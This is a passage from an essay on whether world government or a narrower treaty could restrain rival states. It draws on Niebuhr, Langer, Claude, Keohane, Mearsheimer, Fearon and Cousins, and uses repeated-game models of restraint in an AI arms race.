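Niebuhr argued that national pride would stop nations from giving up sovereignty by a single deliberate act, even if they believed they ought to. Fagley offered more direct evidence, reporting that proposals for world government had already increased Soviet distrust and that the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko had warned the United Nations of serious consequences if anyone tried to revise its new Charter. Fagley also quoted the American senator Arthur Vandenberg, who said the Soviets would not agree to a world state unless they ruled it, and that Americans would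 not either.

The community-first writers found it harder to explain how a world community would begin. Niebuhr thought it might take "ages of tragic history". For the nearer future, he proposed starting with an agreement among the great powers. He argued that these powers could not settle their own disputes without also settling the future of Europe and Asia, which would force them to bring smaller states into their agreements and give those states some constitutional protection. The Spectator's *Factors of Cohesion*, from 1943, likewise held that a world community had to grow, and that the wartime alliance must be its nucleus. But these proposals begin with a bargain between powers that have little in common except an enemy, so they do not really put community first. Morgenthau looked instead to David Mitrany's plan for international bodies with limited practical tasks.

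### Can states reform institutions without reforming people?

In *World Law and World Reform*, the philosopher Susanne Langer (1951) said the critics had the order backwards. She accepted that human beings might never improve, but pointed out that they had often improved their institutions. She said that diplomats and cabinets start wars, and that governments prepare for them for years with ministries, budgets and honours for soldiers, although most people saw war as an outburst of passion. War is itself an institution, and it serves a purpose because states have no court in which to settle their disputes.

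Langer therefore concluded that states can abolish war only by replacing it with something that serves the same purpose. She proposed a system of world courts with binding decisions, and as much legislative, executive and police power as the courts needed to work. The United Nations could grow into such a system by admitting every nation, turning its General Assembly into a legislature, making its court's rulings binding, enlarging its executive and putting all armed forces except national police under international control.

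Langer's main example was child labour. Poor children had always worked too hard, but factories made this misery normal for them. Some people thought the evil would last as long as machines did, and others hoped to soften the hearts of employers. The successful reformers saw that the fault lay with the law, which treated children as their parents' property. They used moral appeals to win over voters and then went to the legislature. Langer thought factory owners were probably no better in 1951 than in 1800, but the horror of child labour had gone.

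The example does show that a reform can work without making the people it restrains morally better. It may even help some of them, since a mill owner who would go bankrupt by giving up child labour alone can afford to do so once a law binds every competitor. Similarly, if a law bound both of the governments racing to build advanced AI, neither would need a kinder leader to slow down.

But the mill owners did not have to consent to the law. The reformers needed only a majority in a legislature that already existed and could enforce its decisions. A treaty binds only the governments that accept it, as if the child labour law had applied only to mill owners who agreed to it. Norms also come earlier in this example than Langer's general argument suggests. The reformers first persuaded voters that child labour was wrong, and the existing legislature then turned that norm into law.

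The plague is Langer's other example. As European cities grew, epidemics became so deadly that doctors had to study their causes and princes had to change how people lived. Officials condemned houses, forbade funerals and took the sick from their families by force. Sanitary laws eventually made city life viable again. Here too an authority already existed, and a prince could condemn a house without its owner's consent. A city could also benefit from cleaner streets even if the next city did nothing, whereas a state that disarms alone may be in greater danger.

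Langer's history includes both the Black Death and vaccination, which came more than four centuries later and protected people from smallpox, not plague. Over that time, rulers and doctors had many chances to learn from failure, and enough people survived each epidemic to try again.

Langer's examples apply best to dangers inside a country, but not well to the government's own programme. A government can restrain a private company or university doing risky work on pathogens much as legislatures restrained factory owners. Langer hoped that citizens who were free to take part in politics would create a world state through the steady pressure of their votes. But this approach gave people in the Soviet Union no way to take part, and no vote elsewhere could commit the Soviet government.

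Langer's better reply to the claim that shared feeling must come first was that institutions shape feelings as well as reflect them, as when patriotic ceremonies make people patriotic. She argued that institutions also change what people need. Rich families in the Middle Ages built castles because no court or police force could protect them. Once courts and police existed, families stopped building castles, though she doubted that any government had ever banned them. She expected a world court to make national armies pointless in the same way.

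In the castle example, a state could keep its defences until it was safe without them, which is much easier to accept than disarming on trust. But somebody would have to enforce the court's rulings against states that still had their weapons, and a state with nuclear weapons is a far stronger opponent than a robber baron was. Langer also conceded that police power rests more on public moral support than on superior force, which is almost exactly Niebuhr's point. She expected a working world authority to attract that support, whereas he thought an authority could not work until it had it.

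Langer was less convincing on civil war. She admitted that it would sometimes happen under a world government, but called it a failure of institutions, whereas international war is an institution that states maintain on purpose. After the American Civil War, nobody fortified the line between North and South. She thought civilisation could survive such accidents. It survived the war of the 1860s, but a civil war in which both sides seized or rebuilt nuclear weapons might be the catastrophe that the world government was meant to prevent.

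### The United States and Switzerland

Both sides claimed the American founding as evidence. Tugwell expected a world government to resemble the federal systems of the United States or Switzerland. More recently, the political theorist Daniele Archibugi has used the American case to argue that "institutions create the demos", meaning that a shared government turns its subjects into one people. Scheuerman replies that a bloody revolution had already united the colonists. The Constitution's preamble gives one aim as forming "a more perfect union", which implies that a less perfect one already existed. Niebuhr similarly called the Constitution the end of a historical process that began with a common fight against Britain, and thought George Washington's prestige as a military leader was immensely important.

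This refutes the idea that the drafters of 1787 created a nation from nothing. But the earlier union was partly an institution. The Articles of Confederation had joined the states under a common congress, and a congress had run the war before that. The method of founding a government also relied on older institutions. *A Commentary on the Preamble*, from the School of Cooperative Individualism, quotes John Adams's account of explaining this method to Congress in 1775. The people would choose representatives to a convention, which could send its draft constitution to their towns for approval if anyone doubted that the people would submit to it. This works only where there are towns able to hold such a vote. The American record therefore fits a gradual process, in which loyalty and common institutions each grew a little at a time, better than it fits either side.

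The founders of the American and Swiss unions did not need to agree on everything. Fagley, though he was arguing for community, stressed that neither union would have existed without compromises between conflicting interests. Hamilton defended the Constitution as a compromise among thirteen states with "dissimilar interests and inclinations". Fagley used this point against federalists who hoped to draft a world constitution without the flaws of compromise, but it also counts against demanding complete consensus before states can unite.

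His other historical point, that the American union, like others, formed against particular outside enemies, is harder for the federalists to answer. The first *Federalist* papers, which Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison wrote to win support for the Constitution, warned of British, French and Spanish threats to American commerce and borders. Hamilton added that separate states would ally with rival European powers and be drawn into Europe's wars. A world government would have no outsiders to unite against. Fagley did not think the atomic bomb could take the place of such enemies, because Americans and Russians feared each other more than they feared war in general.

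The historical record cannot show whether a union needs an outside enemy to form, because no government has ever covered the whole world. Every union has had outsiders, including any that might have formed without an enemy. But the *Federalist* papers do show that the Constitution's supporters, who had good reason to know what would persuade people, thought foreign threats would.

Switzerland is a better case for the institutions-first side than the United States, because its people differed in language and religion. Some of the cantons had been allies since the Middle Ages, but in 1847 they fought a short civil war, with mostly Catholic and conservative cantons on one side. The victors brought in a federal constitution the following year, and several of the defeated cantons voted against it but had to join anyway. The Swiss therefore founded their federal state without a harmonious community,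 but they had centuries of alliance behind them and a winning side strong enough to impose a constitution, and nuclear-armed rivals have neither.

Both countries also support a point Morgenthau made about federal systems. Some reformers admired these systems because they seemed to divide sovereignty, which suggested that a world federation would not need a single centre of force. According to Scheuerman, Morgenthau replied that the American and Swiss systems could both mobilise overwhelming force against a challenger. The American Civil War is the obvious example. The states had shared a constitution for more than seventy years, along with a language and a revolution, but neither their common institutions nor their community prevented the war.

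### Managed pluralism

Inis Claude had once sided with Niebuhr, but by 1974 he thought Niebuhrians and world federalists had made the same mistake. In his VQR essay, he pointed out that they disagreed only about when a community had to appear. Both assumed that a successful country rests on a national community, and that a peaceful world would therefore have to rest on a global one.

Claude began with what people mean by a community. His examples included a cluster of neighbouring farms, a village where everyone knew everyone's business, and a college of fewer than 500 students. Members of such groups know each other, feel alike, expect to settle their quarrels without violence and look after one another. Claude thought this feeling of community weakened as a group grew, until the group was no longer a community. He doubted that even New York or London was one, so he found it incredible that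 the world could become one. He argued that modern transport and mass media were clearly breaking up small communities, but that this was no evidence that they were creating larger ones.

Claude's answer was that successful countries, if they are not communities, hold together through "managed pluralism". A successful country contains many communities that remain different, and it keeps peace among them by accommodating their differences. This requires groups that can adjust to each other and leaders skilled at helping them do so. He concluded that a world community was impossible but also unnecessary, since countries had never needed to be one either.

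Part of this disagreement is about words. Niebuhr called whole nations communities and accepted that they might include very different peoples around a common core, so he and Claude could describe the same country in the same way and differ only over whether to call it a community. But they do disagree about whether a core is necessary. Niebuhr thought even an advanced country still depended partly on the particular history that had first united it, whereas Claude emphasized tolerance and good management.

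Managed pluralism still requires some norms. Claude defined a successful country as one that relies more on persuasion than compulsion, and more on respect for law than on enforcement. The groups in such a country must therefore be willing to obey rules they dislike, tolerate neighbours they disapprove of, and accept less than they want. These norms concern how to handle disagreement, and do not require affection, a common identity or the same idea of a good life.

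Critics doubt that such norms can survive without a stronger bond. The political philosopher David Miller, whom Scheuerman discusses, thinks democracies depend on citizens who obey stop signs when no police officer is watching, because they expect others to do the same. Miller believes a shared national identity is the best source of that trust. But a tourist with no loyalty to the country usually stops at stop signs too. The tourist knows the rule, expects other drivers to follow it and does not want a crash. This suggests that expectations and self-interest can sometimes be enough to make people follow a rule, at least when breaking it would endanger them too.

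The greater difficulty is that the great powers have no government above them to manage their disputes. Within a country, a prime minister can offer a discontented region money or more autonomy, and has courts and police if the offer fails. Claude accepted that his argument led back to the ordinary problems of international relations, in which states have to manage their disagreements themselves. He gives good reason to reject premise 4 if "norms" means a common identity. But if it means only some respect for rules and a willingness to compromise, his theory depends on the premise being at least partly true.

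### How much does a treaty on one technology need?

The Chicago committee's world government would have taken over national armies and abolished foreign ministries. A treaty on one dangerous technology could leave both almost untouched. Its members would need to agree on what it forbids and how to tell whether someone has broken it, and to expect each other to treat it as binding. They could still disagree about property, religion or elections.

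Several community-first writers thought something of this kind might be possible without a world community. Fagley accepted that states might develop an inspection system for weapons of mass destruction if they first built more fellowship in other areas. By 1960, Morgenthau had endorsed an international agency with wide authority over nuclear energy and weapons production as indispensable to human survival.

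In *The Atomic Issue*, Niebuhr (1945) wrote that nobody could put the secret of the bomb into the keeping of an international commission, because only a fraction of the process was secret and scientists had known the principles for decades. Yet in March 1946, according to Lovin's *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, he mentioned the possibility of transferring America's knowledge of the bomb to "some kind of world judicatory". He did so in an essay that attacked world government as a myth, so he evidently thought this a much smaller step. But if the knowledge is already widespread, as his 1945 argument suggests, such a body cannot keep it secret and has to monitor what states do with it.

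States also have some of the necessary norms already. Morgenthau observed that in most cases states had scrupulously followed international law over its four centuries, even with no government above them. He did not think this would be enough in a serious conflict, because enforcement then depended on whether the victim or the violator was stronger. A treaty on a catastrophic technology would matter most in such a conflict, so a good record on ordinary treaties is only modest evidence that states would comply with it.

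The committee members would also have objected. Adler and colleagues argued that a plan to control only weapons of mass destruction would leave states with their armies, diplomats and rivalries, and therefore with reasons to want those weapons. Borgese's point about insurance also applies here. A state with a weak conventional army may see a nuclear weapon as its best protection, so it would lose more from a ban than a state that is strong in other ways. It might reasonably ask for something in return, such as a security guarantee or limits on other weapons, and each addition broadens the treaty.

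Hamilton's objection to enforcing laws against governments can also apply to a narrow treaty. The treaty can require each state to prosecute its own citizens, which would deal with a company that breaks the rules against its government's wishes, but not with a government that breaks them itself. The other members could then impose sanctions, resume their own programmes or go to war. Whether those threats make a government comply depends on what it stands to lose.

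## Can self-interest start cooperation without either?

A government considering breaking an agreement has to think about how the other members will treat it afterwards. If it expects to deal with them for decades, it may have a lot to lose, even if no court has authority over it and it feels no duty to keep its word. Its rivals can see this too, and may trust it to comply for that reason alone. Premise 2 of the circle, that such confidence can come only from a norm or an institution, would then be false.

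Self-interest alone cannot start cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma that states play only once, because each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does. But the two governments racing to build advanced AI decide every few months whether to restrain their programmes, and each can respond to what the other did last time.

### How repetition changes the game

Suppose the two states play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs as before: 5 for building alone, 3 for joint restraint, 1 for joint building and 0 for restraining alone. Each state restrains until the other builds, then builds forever, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger.

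Let *d* be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with this one. It depends on the state's patience and how likely it considers another round. A government that values next year's payoffs at 95% of this year's, and sees a 90% chance that the agreement will still matter next year, has a *d* of about 0.86.

If State A always restrains, it gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, or 3/(1 − *d*). If it builds now, it gets 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good when

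3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least 0.5. The same steps work for any temptation payoff *T*, reward *R* and punishment *P*, and give

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The threat is credible because building is A's own best choice once it expects B to build forever. A therefore needs neither a sense of duty nor a third party in order to punish B.

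If a state can cheat for *k* rounds before the other notices, it collects *T* in each of those rounds, so *d* to the power *k* must now reach the same figure. With *k* = 3, *d* must be at least about 0.79. A bigger prize also makes cheating more tempting. If winning the race is worth 20 instead of 5, *d* must be at least 17/19, or about 0.89, even when the other state notices after one round.

| Temptation payoff | Rounds before the other state notices | Smallest *d* that sustains restraint |
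|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.96 |

The government with a *d* of 0.86 would keep the agreement in the first two cases and break it in the last two.

### Getting started

These conditions are about whether cooperation can last. Starting it is harder, because two states that each expect the other to build will both build, no matter how patient they are.

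Repetition does make the first step less risky. Suppose *d* is 0.8. Two states that follow the trigger rule get a total of 15 each, and two that always build get 5 each. If only one follows the rule, it gets 4 and the builder gets 9. These totals form an assurance game, in which A should follow the rule if it thinks the chance that B is following it too is more than about 14%. In the one-round game, A should build even if it is certain that B won't. The threshold is low in the repeated game because a state that trusts the wrong partner loses only one point before it stops.

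The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) studied which rules do well in repeated games by asking people to submit computer programs that would play each other. The first tournament had 14 entries, plus a program that chose at random, and each pair played 200 rounds. According to the Axelrod library's *Overview of strategies*, the winner was tit for tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The second tournament had more than 60 programs, and tit for tat won again even though the entrants knew the earlier results. Axelrod's short account, also called *The Evolution of Cooperation*, attributes such success to not starting conflicts, hitting back when provoked, forgiving afterwards, and being easy for others to understand.

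Tit for tat can never outscore the player it is facing, because it defects only after the other player has done so. It won the tournaments on total points by getting many programs to cooperate with it. Among programs that always defected, it would have come last. The tournaments show that players who care only about their own scores can do well by reciprocating, as long as enough others reciprocate too.

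Axelrod's best-known human example is the trench warfare of the First World War. Units that faced each other for weeks often avoided shooting to kill as long as the enemy did the same, and they retaliated when the enemy broke the arrangement. They had no treaty, and their commanders wanted them to fight. Some soldiers came to feel that they ought to honour the arrangement, so here a norm seems to have grown out of cooperation that began without one. The truces broke down when headquarters ordered raids that units could not fake.

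This is good evidence that enemies can start cooperating without first agreeing on what they owe each other. But each side could see a violation immediately, and a single shell did limited damage. A secret weapons programme may go unnoticed for longer and do much more damage.

### What norms and institutions add

Patience makes many outcomes possible besides mutual restraint. Suppose A restrains in every round and B builds in one round out of three. A averages 2 points a round and B about 3.7. Both do better than the 1 point they would get if both always built, so sufficiently patient states could sustain this arrangement. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. Keohane treats it as a limit on theories of self-interest, since nobody can predict which outcome will emerge without knowing the context of the states' dealings.

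A norm can help states settle on one outcome. If both already think equal limits are fair, they are more likely to expect equal limits from each other. A norm can also establish what counts as cheating. Without one, one government might consider a large medical AI model harmless while the other considers it a breach. Under a grim trigger, that one misunderstanding would end cooperation permanently. Under tit for tat, the two sides could keep punishing each other in turn.

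These tasks do not require much of a norm. Two states could settle on equal limits because equality is the obvious choice, without thinking that anyone ought to obey them. Premise 3 is much less convincing for this kind of shared expectation, since rivals can form one without an institution to spread or protect it.

An institution can help by shortening the delay before states notice cheating. If inspectors cut the delay from three rounds to one, the required *d* falls from 0.79 to 0.5, even though neither state has become more patient or honest. Self-interested states therefore have a reason to want inspectors.

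In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane developed this idea into a theory of institutions. Many scholars then believed that cooperation depended on a dominant state, and American dominance seemed to be declining. Keohane accepted the realist assumption that states are self-interested, but argued that they would want institutions anyway, because institutions supply information and cut transaction costs, which are the costs of negotiating, monitoring and enforcing an agreement. With a standing body, states don't have to renegotiate every procedure, can trade concessions across several issues, and can learn who is complying.

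Keohane therefore predicted in a 1988 article that states would create institutions where the gains from agreement are large compared with the difficulty of setting one up. If agreement is almost effortless, states do not need an institution, and if it is too difficult, they cannot build one. The second case is a serious possibility for rivals who would have to open their most secret laboratories. Keohane also admitted that researchers had not yet used the theory to explain why institutions existed on some issues and not on others. He was unsure how far a good reputation motivates governments, since those that had defaulted on their debts did not seem to have paid higher interest rates later.

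As Bates objected, a theory of why states want an institution also has to explain who will pay for it. Repetition can give states a reason to pay. If all ten states in the earlier example pay $1 million a year for the inspectorate, each gets back $4 million, a gain of $3 million. A state that stops paying gains $3.6 million until the others stop too, and nothing after that. By the same formula, *d* needs to be only about 0.17 for a state to keep paying.

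The threat is not very believable, though, because punishing the tenth state would also hurt the other nine, which would still gain $2.6 million each from running the inspectorate without it. Even three paying states would be better off keeping the inspectorate open. So repetition reduces second-order free-riding but does not remove it, and the problem is worse when retaliation is dangerous. If nine states resumed risky work on pathogens because a tenth had cheated, they would increase the danger to themselves.

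### Does it matter who gains more?

Tit for tat won Axelrod's tournaments on total points, even though some opponents slightly outscored it in individual matches. Realists doubt that states can ignore such gaps. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) argued that states must care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival, because they cannot be sure of each other's intentions and have nobody to rescue them. A state might turn down a deal that would benefit it because the other side would gain more and could later turn that advantage into military strength.

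To model this in the repeated game, suppose each state subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own. The temptation payoff stays at 5, but the reward falls to 1.5 and the punishment to 0.5, so the required *d* rises from 0.5 to about 0.78. If each state subtracts all of its rival's payoff, mutual restraint and mutual building are both worth 0, and no amount of patience can sustain restraint.

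Mearsheimer does not think this rules out cooperation. He argues that rivals can make deals that roughly reflect their relative power, as the superpowers did when they signed several arms control agreements during the Cold War. His main claim is that institutions mirror the balance of power and have little effect of their own.

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, replied that relative gains matter a great deal in some conditions and very little in others. They matter less when there are several major states or when military technology favours defence, and Mearsheimer himself makes an exception for states whose nuclear forces can survive an attack. Institutions can also reassure states about relative gains, for example by disclosing each member's military spending. Keohane and Martin added that governments would hardly invest so much in NATO and the European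 Union if institutions made no difference. This investment suggests that institutions matter but doesn't prove it, because governments also spend money on things that do not work.

Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, criticises the assumption that national survival is an absolute goal. A state that put survival above everything else would refuse a very large benefit if it brought even a tiny extra risk of defeat.

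Fearon (1998) replies in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that relative gains block a deal only if the states cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves the balance between them. For instance, if state A has twice as many missiles as state B, they could agree on limits that keep that ratio.

These replies work better for most treaties than for the AI race. The race may have only two leading states, and each may fear that a small lead will grow into a large military advantage, so relative gains are likely to matter a lot. Fearon's solution is also hard to apply because nobody knows what ratio of computing power would keep the two sides equally safe.

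### A long future can delay agreement

In the formula, a longer future means a higher *d*, which makes agreements easier to enforce. Fearon argues that a long future can also make them harder to reach. States must choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and each will prefer different terms. If the terms will last for decades, it is worth holding out for better ones.

In his model, two states must choose between two deals. Both states prefer either deal to none, but one deal favours the first state and the other favours the second. Each waits for the other to give in, and both are worse off without an agreement in the meantime. In one example, agreement is worth 20% more to a state if it gets its preferred deal than if it gets the other. If both states discount the future by 10% a year, they take a year on average to agree in the slowest equilibrium. Halving the discount rate to 5%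 doubles the average delay to two years. As the rate approaches zero, the expected delay grows without limit.

Fearon uses this to explain the early Cold War arms race, when both superpowers had good reason to expect to deal with each other for decades. In June 1955, the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads this as holding out for better terms. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista thought most American officials simply preferred an arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. The Dulles memo fits Fearon's reading well, but Fearon presents the case as a preliminary assessment, not a systematic test of the theory.

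The model also leaves out compromise. When states can compromise and each knows what the other would accept, bargaining models usually predict immediate agreement. Long delays can return when each side hides how much it would concede, as governments usually do.

Holding out is less attractive when a state loses a lot by having no agreement. In Fearon's example, if those losses were ten times as high for both states, the average delay would fall from a year to about five weeks. A shared danger might therefore speed up the bargaining, if both governments believe in it.

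Institutions can help with bargaining as well as enforcement. They create precedents, set out who may propose what, and embarrass a state that causes talks to break down. Deadlines help if negotiators believe in them. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made their key concessions in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. When there are several parties, a state that holds out is also under pressure because the others may go ahead without it. That pressure is weak when the state is one of the two leaders in a race and no agreement is worth much without it.

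### Do states keep only easy promises?

States comply with most of their treaties despite little enforcement. Scholars including Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes concluded that threats of punishment hardly matter. They attribute most violations to unclear rules, a lack of administrative capacity or unexpected changes, and consider advice, assistance and openness the best remedies.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, objected that states choose which treaties to sign. States may comply so well because they mostly promise to do what they would have done anyway, just as a school orchestra that stops rehearsing may make no more mistakes if it switches to easier music. Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it requires its members to depart far from what they would otherwise do, and shallow if it requires only a small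 change.

They illustrate this with a repeated game in which two states would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. With a *d* of 0.95, the threat of just two rounds of punishment can sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Even the threat of permanent punishment can sustain a cut of only about 37%.

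Arms control provides some of the evidence. The SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required real cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and its members broke it more often. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret.

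The START treaty is harder to reconcile with the theory, because it cut accountable warheads by about 40% and had no strong means of enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the cuts may look deeper than they were, since the Soviet political system that had built those weapons no longer existed. That is plausible, but it means the theory depends heavily on guesses about what states would have done without a treaty.

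Their clearest example of better enforcement comes from oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil they could discharge at sea, but discharges were between three and thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to carry equipment that reduced the need for discharges. A port could check for the equipment and detain a ship that lacked it, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. In terms of the repeated game, the new rule made cheating quicker to detect and lowered its payoff.

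A good general record of compliance with treaties is weak evidence that self-interest alone could sustain a treaty on a catastrophic technology. That treaty would have to be deep, because its members would be giving up something they badly wanted. Downs and colleagues concede, however, that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution together. Such changes can reduce the incentive to cheat, so a deep agreement needs less enforcement.

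### When the first defection decides everything

In the repeated game, a state that cheats suffers later because its victim can still retaliate. Mearsheimer warns that a state that loses in the short run "may not be around for the long haul". He thinks the danger is greatest in military affairs, where weapons can shift the balance of power quickly enough for the cheating state to win decisively. Fearon makes a similar point about civil wars, in which a faction that breaks a power-sharing deal may weaken its opponents permanently.

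Suppose a secret weapons programme has a probability *q* of giving the cheat a permanent lead, after which it gets 5 in every round. Otherwise the other state notices after one round, and both build forever. Restraint is worthwhile only if *d*(1 − *q*) is at least 0.5. If *q* is 25%, *d* must be at least about 0.67, and if *q* is 40%, at least about 0.83. Once *q* reaches 50%, no value of *d* below 1 is high enough. A patient state may be more tempted to cheat than an impatient one, because it cares more about the later years in which it would hold its lead.

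Cooperation also becomes harder to start. In the earlier example with a *d* of 0.8, a state needed only a 14% chance that its rival would reciprocate. If the victim loses 100 points in the first betrayal, that threshold rises to about 94%, even if the victim survives and can retaliate afterwards. Each state then needs nearly as much confidence in its rival as a strong norm or a reliable inspectorate would have had to provide.

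If each government believes that the first to build a certain AI system will gain a permanent lead, each will act on that belief, even if it is mistaken. Fearon (1995) describes the general difficulty as a commitment problem, in which two states may both prefer a bargain to conflict, but neither can credibly promise to keep it once circumstances change.

Knowing when the race will end undermines cooperation even if the winner's lead is not permanent. If both states know which round will be the last, each will build in that round, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. Neither then has a reason to restrain itself in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But cooperation can survive if the states are unsure which round will be the last. Uncertainty about when AI will reach a decisive level might therefore help for a while, though it would help less as both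 sides came to believe that level was near.

Self-interest is more likely to produce cooperation when states interact repeatedly and the victim of cheating can still respond. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Each could easily detect a test by the other and resume its own, and one more test would not have won the Cold War. With a ban on secretly developing a decisive weapon, cheating would be hard to detect and could bring a decisive gain, unless the states could find ways to detect it early or limit how much a cheater gained before being caught.

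## Can a common danger change what states want?

Repeated interaction can make selfish states keep a bargain without changing what they want, but a danger that threatens both sides may change it. If two rivals both fear what racing could lead to, they might hold back even without a norm, an institution or the expectation of dealing with each other for decades.

Danger can alter a state's interests in three ways. First, the harm it faces may change, as it did when long-range missiles exposed countries that oceans had once protected. Second, its beliefs about the harm may change even if the harm itself does not. A large nuclear war in 1975 might have darkened the sky with smoke, but scientists worked out this effect only in the 1980s. Third, a government may come to value the survival of foreigners for its own sake. This third change is much closer to a norm than the first two, which leave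 a state as selfish as it was.

### Five versions of the race

The table shows what one state gets in the original prisoner's dilemma and in four more dangerous versions of it.

| What the race is like | Builds alone | Both restrain | Both build | Restrains alone | Best choice in a single round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special danger | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Build |
| A joint race is disastrous | 5 | 3 | −5 | −10 | Build |
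| Racing alone is dangerous too | 2 | 3 | −5 | −10 | Do what the other state does |
| A joint race is worse than falling behind | 5 | 3 | −5 | −3 | Do the opposite |
| Racing alone is dangerous and falling behind is bearable | 2 | 3 | −5 | −3 | Restrain |

In the second row, both governments expect a joint race to end very badly, and a state that restrains itself alone does even worse because it faces both the dangerous technology and a dominant rival. If they play once, each still does better by racing whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and −5 is more than −10. If they play repeatedly, the formula for the grim trigger gives a minimum *d* of (5 − 3)/(5 + 5), or 0.2, down from 0.5, because the race that follows cheating is now worse for the cheat. But that race is also worse for the victim, who might prefer to forgive the cheating and renegotiate, and a state that expects to be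 forgiven has less reason not to cheat.

In the third row, a state that builds alone also endangers itself. It may lose control of its own system, for example, so its payoff falls from 5 to 2. This makes an assurance game. If *p* is the chance that the other state restrains itself, restraint is worth 3*p* − 10(1 − *p*) and building is worth 2*p* − 5(1 − *p*). Restraint is better only when *p* is at least 5/6, or about 83%. Both states now prefer mutual restraint, but each must be very confident that the other will restrain itself before it will do the same.

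In the fourth row, falling behind is unpleasant but better than a joint race. Game theorists call this chicken, after drivers who speed towards each other to see who swerves. A state should give way if it thinks the other will probably race. Each state therefore gains by convincing its rival that it will race whatever happens. If both try this, they may get the disaster both wanted to avoid.

Fear alone is enough to produce restraint only in the last row. There, restraint is each state's best choice whatever the other does, so neither needs any confidence in its rival.

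Governments may also disagree about which row they are in. Suppose a state that builds alone gets a payoff of 5 minus 10 times the chance that its own system causes a disaster. A government that puts this chance at 30% expects 2 and would match a rival's restraint. One that puts it at 10% expects 4, so in a single round it would build even if it were certain the other side would not. If the more worried government knows this, it will build as well, however worried it is, so changing only one side's beliefs helps little in this case.

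### The atomic solvent

Twelve days after Hiroshima, the magazine editor Norman Cousins argued in *Modern Man Is Obsolete* (1945) that the will to survive could change what people wanted. He thought people had always been able to change and now had the strongest possible reason to. He wanted the full danger kept before the public because he believed only people who saw it would make the necessary decisions. He considered a shared fate a sufficient basis for a community and for a world government.

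He cited head-hunters who had given up the practice within a generation as evidence that humans can adapt. He conceded that they had done so mainly because of outside pressure and fear of punishment. This weakens the comparison considerably, because no outside power can punish all states.

Cousins later wrote of an "atomic solvent", meaning that fear of atomic war could dissolve the older fears that kept nations apart. Fagley was answering this hope when he argued that Americans and Russians feared each other more than they feared war in general. In an earlier article, *The Atomic Bomb and the Crisis of Man* (1945), he had warned that fear by itself would encourage sudden attacks, because competing states would see striking first as the way to survive. The suspicion that made international control necessary would also make it extremely difficult to achieve.

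In *The United Nations*, an essay from that organisation's first months, John Foster Dulles gave other reasons to doubt that fear is enough to make nations cooperate. He argued that by the time a danger of war is obvious, national emotion and prestige are so involved that a peaceful settlement is almost impossible, and that some peoples care about more than safety. He thought nations needed a reward for fellowship as well as a penalty for conflict.

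Both sides of this dispute can be right about fear, because it affects two different payoffs. In the assurance game, a state that restrains risks losing the gap between building together and restraining alone, which is 5 points in the third row, to gain the gap between joint restraint and building alone, which is 1 point. It therefore needs to be at least 5/(5 + 1), or about 83%, confident that its rival will restrain too. Cousins stressed how terrible a joint race would be. If that payoff falls from −5 to −9 and nothing else changes, the required confidence drops to 50%. Fagley stressed the danger of trusting the wrong rival. If the payoff for restraining alone falls from −10 to −20 instead, the required confidence rises to about 94%. If fear lowers both payoffs equally, the threshold does not change.

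The early record favours Fagley. Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* cites the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who held in 1946 that even a 99% guarantee against cheating was not good enough. No powerful supranational body for arms control emerged during or after the Cold War. The hydrogen bomb and the intercontinental missile made war far more dangerous in the 1950s, yet *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) finds that few people in the West responded by demanding a new kind of government. Niebuhr and Morgenthau were surprising exceptions. Both had warned against attempting a world state too soon, but around 1960 they concluded that the new weapons had made one logically necessary.

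Fear did help to produce a smaller agreement, the test ban of 1963. Fallout from nuclear tests was spreading through the environment, and the public was alarmed. Arms Control Wonk (2017), an arms control blog, credits some of the public pressure to SANE, a citizens' group that Cousins chaired. The ban fits the bottom rows of the table fairly well, because a government that tested in the atmosphere exposed its own citizens to fallout. Both superpowers gave up the tests that were poisoning them but continued the arms race with underground tests, which they thought made them stronger.

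### When the attacker is also a victim

In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people are secure only when they avoid both anarchy and hierarchy, and that new technology enlarges the area over which they must do so. Artillery helped kings defeat feudal lords and rule larger territories. Nuclear missiles have since made those territorial states easy to destroy as well. Deudney concludes that security now requires a form of world government. He proposes a system of mutual restraints and divided powers, which he calls "negarchy", rather than a world state with a monopoly of force, which could become a tyranny.

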